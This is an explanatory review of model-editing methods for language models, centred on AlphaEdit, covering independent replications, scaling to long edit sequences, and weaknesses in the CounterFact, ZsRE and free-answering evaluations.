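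The second problem is that the edited matrices grow. After 10,000 edits their norm, a measure of overall size, had about doubled under AlphaEdit and grown more than tenfold under MEMIT. Larger matrices produce larger outputs, which outweigh the contributions of other layers. Layer 8's share of the total contribution rose from 1% to 7% under AlphaEdit and to almost 40% under MEMIT. ENCORE combines early stopping with a penalty on the distance between the edited matrix and the original one. By the inequality above, limiting that distance would also limit AlphaEdit's leak.

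Batch size also matters. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, edited LLaMA3 one fact at a time and found that AlphaEdit's editing success and the model's language ability declined sharply after about 2,000 edits. Fang and colleagues had reported stable general abilities up to 3,000 edits, but making 2,000 edits in batches of 100 takes only 20 updates, compared with 2,000 updates when editing one fact at a time.

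To explain the decline, Liu, Liu and colleagues derived upper limits on the norm of the edited matrix after t edits. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the limit grows in proportion to t. For methods that penalize disturbance to earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, it is

‖W₀‖ + C(1 + log t),

where W₀ is the original matrix and C depends on the sizes of the keys and of the gaps to close. For their own method the limit is simply ‖W₀‖ + C.

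This ranking of methods agrees with their experiments, but the logarithm alone can't explain a collapse. Between 2,000 and 10,000 edits, 1 + log t rises only from 8.6 to 10.2. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that C can increase as the weights grow, which would allow much faster growth near collapse. The update rule in their main analysis also uses MEMIT's K₀K₀ᵀ term instead of the projector, so it is a better description of how AlphaEdit treats earlier edits than of the null space.

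Their remedy is an update that gives the same weights as editing all the facts so far in one batch. They derive versions for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and the AlphaEdit version keeps the projection. The update needs a copy of the original model to compute keys and gaps, and it matches batch editing exactly only if the edits in different layers are independent. With the MEMIT version, the model Qwen3-8B gave the new answer for 91.3% of CounterFact facts after 10,000 single edits, but for only 49.0% of paraphrases.

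UltraEdit, by Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), drops the null space, using neither a projector nor a sample of preserved facts. For each edit, it rescales the model's internal state and the gradient, which gives the direction of the desired change, using a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. It then computes the weight change with one least-squares formula. Gu and colleagues report high accuracy after as many as 2 million edits on a dataset they built.

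In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that recent editors that last over long runs all use this kind of rescaling, and that performance collapses at once without it. They prove that rescaling combined with a penalty on large changes keeps updates bounded in size and increasingly orthogonal to one another. If they are right, keeping updates small and close to orthogonal matters more over long runs than protecting a fixed set of directions. NeuralDB avoids the problem of limited room in the weights by storing edits in an external database, and its developers present it as a way to reach 100,000 facts.

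In the limitations section of the published AlphaEdit paper, Fang and colleagues name multimodal and reasoning models as open questions but do not mention longer runs of edits. Three of them, including both first authors, also co-wrote *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025). Its method trains a separate network to produce the edits, so it is an alternative approach to long runs rather than a defense of AlphaEdit's guarantee.

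## Independent replication and criticism of the benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from Fang and colleagues, who developed AlphaEdit, or from teams with a competing method. Suresh and Hariharan, who list themselves as independent, had no editing method of their own. They ran the published AlphaEdit code, changing it only to resolve software dependencies, and then extended the tests to newer models and longer runs.

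### The original experiments repeated

The rerun used 2,000 edits in batches of 100, as in the original experiment. The table gives the CounterFact scores that Fang and colleagues reported, followed by those from the rerun.

| CounterFact, reported / rerun | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 98.90 / 99.25 | 94.22 / 93.40 | 67.88 / 68.96 | 622.49 / 569.48 | 32.40 / 3.44 |
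| GPT-J | 99.75 / 99.80 | 96.38 / 96.05 | 75.48 / 75.70 | 618.50 / 522.45 | 42.08 / 15.44 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.50 / 99.50 | 93.95 / 94.60 | 66.39 / 66.05 | 597.88 / 546.99 | 39.38 / 2.57 |

The rerun's efficacy, generalization and specificity scores are within about one point of the original results. On ZsRE, however, the largest gap is about two points, in generalization on GPT2-XL. The results are clearly reproducible, although rerunning the same code can't expose a mistake in it.

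A second team, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), obtained nearly the same efficacy for AlphaEdit on LLaMA3. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, they measured 99.4 on a version of CounterFact, again after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. But when they gave the older methods AlphaEdit's protection for earlier edits, MEMIT scored 99.6, compared with the 65.65 that Fang and colleagues had measured. The MEMIT formula that Fang and colleagues print includes a term for this protection, but their MEMIT run may have left it out. Much of AlphaEdit's lead in efficacy on LLaMA3 therefore seems to come from protecting earlier edits rather than from the projection. Liu, Xu and colleagues did not measure specificity, where the projection should matter most.

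Only the consistency score clearly failed to replicate. Editing can't fully explain this, because even the unedited LLaMA3 scored only 3.55 in the rerun, compared with 24.14 in the AlphaEdit paper. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the text-generation function, which sets up each batch according to its shortest prompt. This may misalign the stored intermediate results for longer prompts and produce incoherent text. When they switched to a standard function and ran prompts one at a time, the unedited models' scores moved closer to the published ones, but the edited models' scores stayed low and their text was still incoherent.

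Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the code contains a further fault or editing harms free writing in a way that the probability-based scores do not measure. They give no scores for the repaired run. Until someone settles this, the AlphaEdit paper's results for fluency and consistency are less secure than its other three.

### Newer models

Suresh and Hariharan next edited five models that the AlphaEdit paper did not cover. Each cell gives the score before and after 2,000 edits.

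| Model | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact specificity | ZsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 15.25 → 91.70 | 85.12 → 59.97 | 29.85 → 88.04 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.20 → 97.45 | 87.14 → 66.46 | 32.66 → 92.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.65 → 99.80 | 84.01 → 79.97 | 40.93 → 96.81 |
| Gemma2-2B | 12.80 → 45.25 | 86.08 → 55.24 | 10.85 → 0.43 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 46.35 → 48.85 | 54.46 → 49.70 | 2.15 → 0.00 |

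AlphaEdit got its best result in the study on Qwen2.5-3B, where its specificity on CounterFact fell by four points, compared with about twenty on LLaMA3.

A scoring error caused part of Gemma's initial failure. Its tokenizer puts a start marker in front of every string, so the test checked the marker instead of the answer. Editing still failed after Suresh and Hariharan fixed this. They attribute the remaining failure to a normalization step that Gemma2 applies to the output of each feed-forward module, which they argue undermines the null-space guarantee.

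That explanation is only partly right. If an edit leaves the module's output for a preserved key unchanged, the normalization receives the same input and returns the same result, so it can't break the guarantee. It can, however, prevent an edit from adding a new fact. Apart from learned scale factors, this kind of normalization divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become about (0.85, 1.13). An update that doubles the module's output would then have no effect on the rest of the model, although AlphaEdit's formula assumes that the whole change reaches it.

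If the edits had only failed to insert new facts, Gemma's ZsRE efficacy would have stayed near 10.85. It fell almost to zero, so the edits also did damage. One untested possibility is that the updates grew larger as they kept missing their targets. Because the projection is only approximate, larger updates would also have disturbed more of the knowledge it is meant to protect.

The result for Phi-3 is weak evidence about AlphaEdit, because the test barely worked on the unedited model. Given "The capital of France is", Phi-3 assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.00014 and "Berlin" 0.00017, although it wrote coherent and accurate text when it could continue freely. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Phi-3's fused attention matrices interfere with the step that locates a fact. But fusing matrices mostly means storing them side by side, which doesn't change what they compute, and the matrix that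 AlphaEdit edits is still separate.

### Runs of 5,000 and 10,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan conclude that AlphaEdit's protection breaks down after about 5,000 edits. The CounterFact efficacy scores behind this are odd:

| CounterFact efficacy | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
| LLaMA3 | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
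| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models score within two points of 50%, which is chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up. But in that case, models of different sizes should fail after different numbers of edits, and the null space would stay full as editing continued.

GPT-J's recovery is even harder to explain. The reported standard errors are consistent with testing every fact edited so far, so an efficacy of 97.83% at 10,000 edits means that about 217 edits failed. Even if all of those were among the first 5,000, about 4,783 of the early edits were working by then, up from about 2,414 at the 5,000-edit mark. More than 2,300 failed edits would have had to start working while AlphaEdit was writing other facts. A fault in the 5,000-edit run or its scoring is more likely, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery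 is an artifact.

The replication's 10,000-edit score for LLaMA3 is more trustworthy because it is close to the 72.6 and 72.7 that two competing teams measured. It is also the first confirmation of that decline by researchers without a rival method. For GPT2-XL, however, Wang and colleagues measured 92.42 at 10,000 edits, nearly twice the replication's 48.48.

General abilities also declined, but more gradually. The table gives LLaMA3's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on the MMLU exam and two tests that the AlphaEdit paper did not use, BoolQ and XSTest. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no reading questions. XSTest mixes dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

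| LLaMA3 (8B), F1 | Unedited | 3,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 6,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| BoolQ | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| XSTest | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

LLaMA3 still had most of its general ability after 5,000 edits, which is another reason to doubt that the model had collapsed by then. Its scores on BoolQ and XSTest fell sharply between 5,000 and 6,000 edits.

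If the XSTest score is the average F1 of the two classes, a model that responds the same way every time would score 0.33 on a balanced test. The drop to 0.33 could therefore mean that the model refuses everything, refuses nothing, or can no longer respond sensibly, so it does not necessarily show that the model became more likely to help with dangerous requests.

LLaMA3's scores up to 3,000 edits broadly support Fang and colleagues' claim that general ability survives editing, but Llama3.2-3B is a counterexample. Its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits and to 0.09 after 2,000. Its efficacy on CounterFact was still 97.45 after 2,000 edits, so a high editing score does not rule out severe damage to general ability.

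### How CounterFact and ZsRE score an edit

CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Suppose a model is edited to output "English" instead of "French" as someone's native language, and it then gives "English" a probability of 2%, "French" 1% and "Italian" 40%. The edit counts as a success, although the model would output "Italian".

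Liu, Xu and colleagues tested AlphaEdit under a stricter rule that also requires the model's output to match the new answer exactly. AlphaEdit's main result on LLaMA3 changed little, with the success rate falling from 99.4% to 95.6% on their version of CounterFact. The rate fell much further on the related dataset Wiki-CounterFact, from 92.4% to 65.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 96.4% to 86.0% on CounterFact and from 86.7% to 42.0% on Wiki-CounterFact.

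Specificity on CounterFact is lenient in the same way. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) splits the prompts for an unedited LLaMA3 into two nearly equal groups. The model scored 35.7 on one group and 0 on the other under a stricter measure of accuracy, but 97.6 and 81.2 under a more lenient one. The lenient scores average almost exactly the 89.48 reported in the AlphaEdit paper. A high specificity score before editing therefore doesn't show that the model could state the relevant facts.

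ZsRE's specificity score has a different problem. It measures how often the model answers unrelated questions correctly, and even the unedited LLaMA3 gets only about a third of them right. Most of the answers are therefore wrong before editing, and damage to them can't lower the score. The score can also improve when edits change answers they should not affect, as it did in Suresh and Hariharan's test of Qwen2.5-3B, where it rose from 37.23 to 46.26.

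These tests are still useful, though they are better suited to comparing methods than to predicting what a user will see. They take little compute, they put every method through the same procedure, and comparing two probabilities can reveal a shift before it changes the model's answer. They can also detect AlphaEdit's failures, since its decline on LLaMA3 at 10,000 edits appeared in ordinary CounterFact scores. In the replication, only the scores based on probabilities could be reproduced.

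### Letting the model answer freely

Many editing tests use teacher forcing. If the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test supplies "Wilhelm Conrad" before checking the last word, even if the model would have begun with another name. An early mistake therefore can't cause later ones, and the model can't continue past the length of the correct answer.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how much the usual evaluation overstates the success of editing methods. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual evaluation. They did not test AlphaEdit. The two methods in the study most closely related to it, ROME and MEMIT, had success rates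 of 58.5% and 55.2%, while GRACE's was 1.2%.

They also changed the test conditions one at a time, using 3,000 questions and single edits to Llama-3-8b. The table shows MEMIT's success rate with the question alone and with instructions before the question.

| Test conditions for MEMIT | Question only | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 96.5 | 90.7 |
| Free answering, cut to the correct length | 92.9 | 78.6 |
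| Same answers, graded by a language model | 88.6 | 70.4 |
| Free answering until the model stops | 46.1 | 52.9 |

Teacher forcing accounted for 4 to 12 points of the drop. The largest loss came from letting the model continue after the answer, when it often repeated itself or added something irrelevant or false. Whether that should count as a failed edit depends on how the model is used. A program could remove the repetition from "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but a person chatting with the model would see all of it.

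Success rates on the older datasets also fell less under the stricter evaluation than one would expect from the headline figure. For single edits with MEMIT on Llama-3-8b, success fell from 99.8% to 88.2% on CounterFact, compared with 96.7% to 64.9% on QAEdit.

Sequential editing did much worse. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, average success was about 10%, and MEMIT on Llama-3-8b scored zero even with teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues call their work an existence proof, not an exhaustive assessment, so it doesn't establish how AlphaEdit would do. But AlphaEdit finds its target values by the same kind of search as MEMIT, and that search doesn't train the model to stop after the answer. This and the incoherent text in the replication are both reasons to run the same test on AlphaEdit.

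Researchers have begun to change how they evaluate knowledge editing. EasyEdit, the toolkit Yang and colleagues used, revised its evaluation in March 2025, a month after their paper appeared. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free answering as a core measure and cites Yang and colleagues' work as the reason.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested AlphaEdit and eight other locate-then-edit methods. They suspected that an edit merely links a name to an answer, whatever the rest of the sentence means. For example, after editing a model to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, they prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On the CounterFact data, LLaMA3 edited with AlphaEdit still produced the new answer for 73.1% of such negated prompts, compared with 95.6% of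 the ordinary ones. When they used the negated sentence for the edit and the ordinary one for the test, the rate was 83.0%.

This result is likely given how these methods work. They change the model's output at the last piece of the subject's name, here "Darrieux". These models process text from left to right, so words after the name cannot affect the key at that point, and the edit adds the same push toward "English" in both prompts. Only the later processing of "not" could prevent the wrong answer.

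Even so, the paper overstates its case when it reports that all nine methods collapse entirely under negation on all four datasets. On Wiki-CounterFact, AlphaEdit's rate for negated prompts was only 4.2%. The tables also omit the unedited models. If those models often give the same answer after "is not" as after "is", part of the problem is a general weakness with negation that editing did not cause.

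A second test checked whether the edited model classified a statement of the new fact as true. On LLaMA3, AlphaEdit scored 76.5% on the CounterFact data, the best of the nine methods, and it also came first on ZsRE and Wiki-CounterFact. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, it scored only 31.2% on CounterFact. The edited models often produced the new answer but did not classify it as true.

### Reasoning, long texts and real updates

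A useful edit should also change the model's answers to questions that depend on the edited fact, but AlphaEdit seldom achieved this in its authors' own test on MQuAKE. Letting the model reason step by step raised AlphaEdit's score on GPT-J from 5.03 to only 9.14, compared with 6.13 for MEMIT. Failure to store the facts is probably not the main reason, since LLaMA3 gave the new answer to 91.4% of the direct prompts when Liu, Xu and colleagues edited MQuAKE facts into it.

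To evaluate longer texts, Fang and colleagues used LEME, which rates whether a passage agrees with the edit, with other facts and with itself. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit scored 3.34, 3.80 and 5.42 on these measures, and MEMIT scored 2.11, 2.02 and 3.84. These ratings show that AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT, but not that the passages were good enough to use.

Fang and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit on wiki_recent, a dataset of facts recently added to Wikidata. Its edits succeeded in 96.10% of cases, but its score for applying the new facts in reasoning was 57.30. For this test and a companion one on biographies, they automatically excluded facts that produced unusually large internal states in LLaMA3. They did this because forcing those edits could have destabilized the model, but someone who needs to correct a particular fact can't always leave it out.

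Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of real updates, but did not include AlphaEdit. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, they compared successive snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the changes into WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 question-answer pairs, about fifty times as many facts as in the longest AlphaEdit runs described here. ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which stores its changes separately, lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to the unedited model's level within 10,000 updates.

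Thede and colleagues found that two simpler approaches did better than specialized editing methods. One was retrieval, which keeps the new facts in a database and adds the two most relevant ones to each prompt. It was nearly perfectly accurate on the updates themselves, but took up to twice as long to run. It hardly helped with questions that combine two facts, because it found both facts for only 10% of those questions. The other approach was ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added weights, which were averaged with earlier versions after each round. This did not make the model slower to run. Thede and colleagues therefore recommend comparing new editing methods with these simpler approaches. AlphaEdit's main experiment had seven baselines, which included neither of them.
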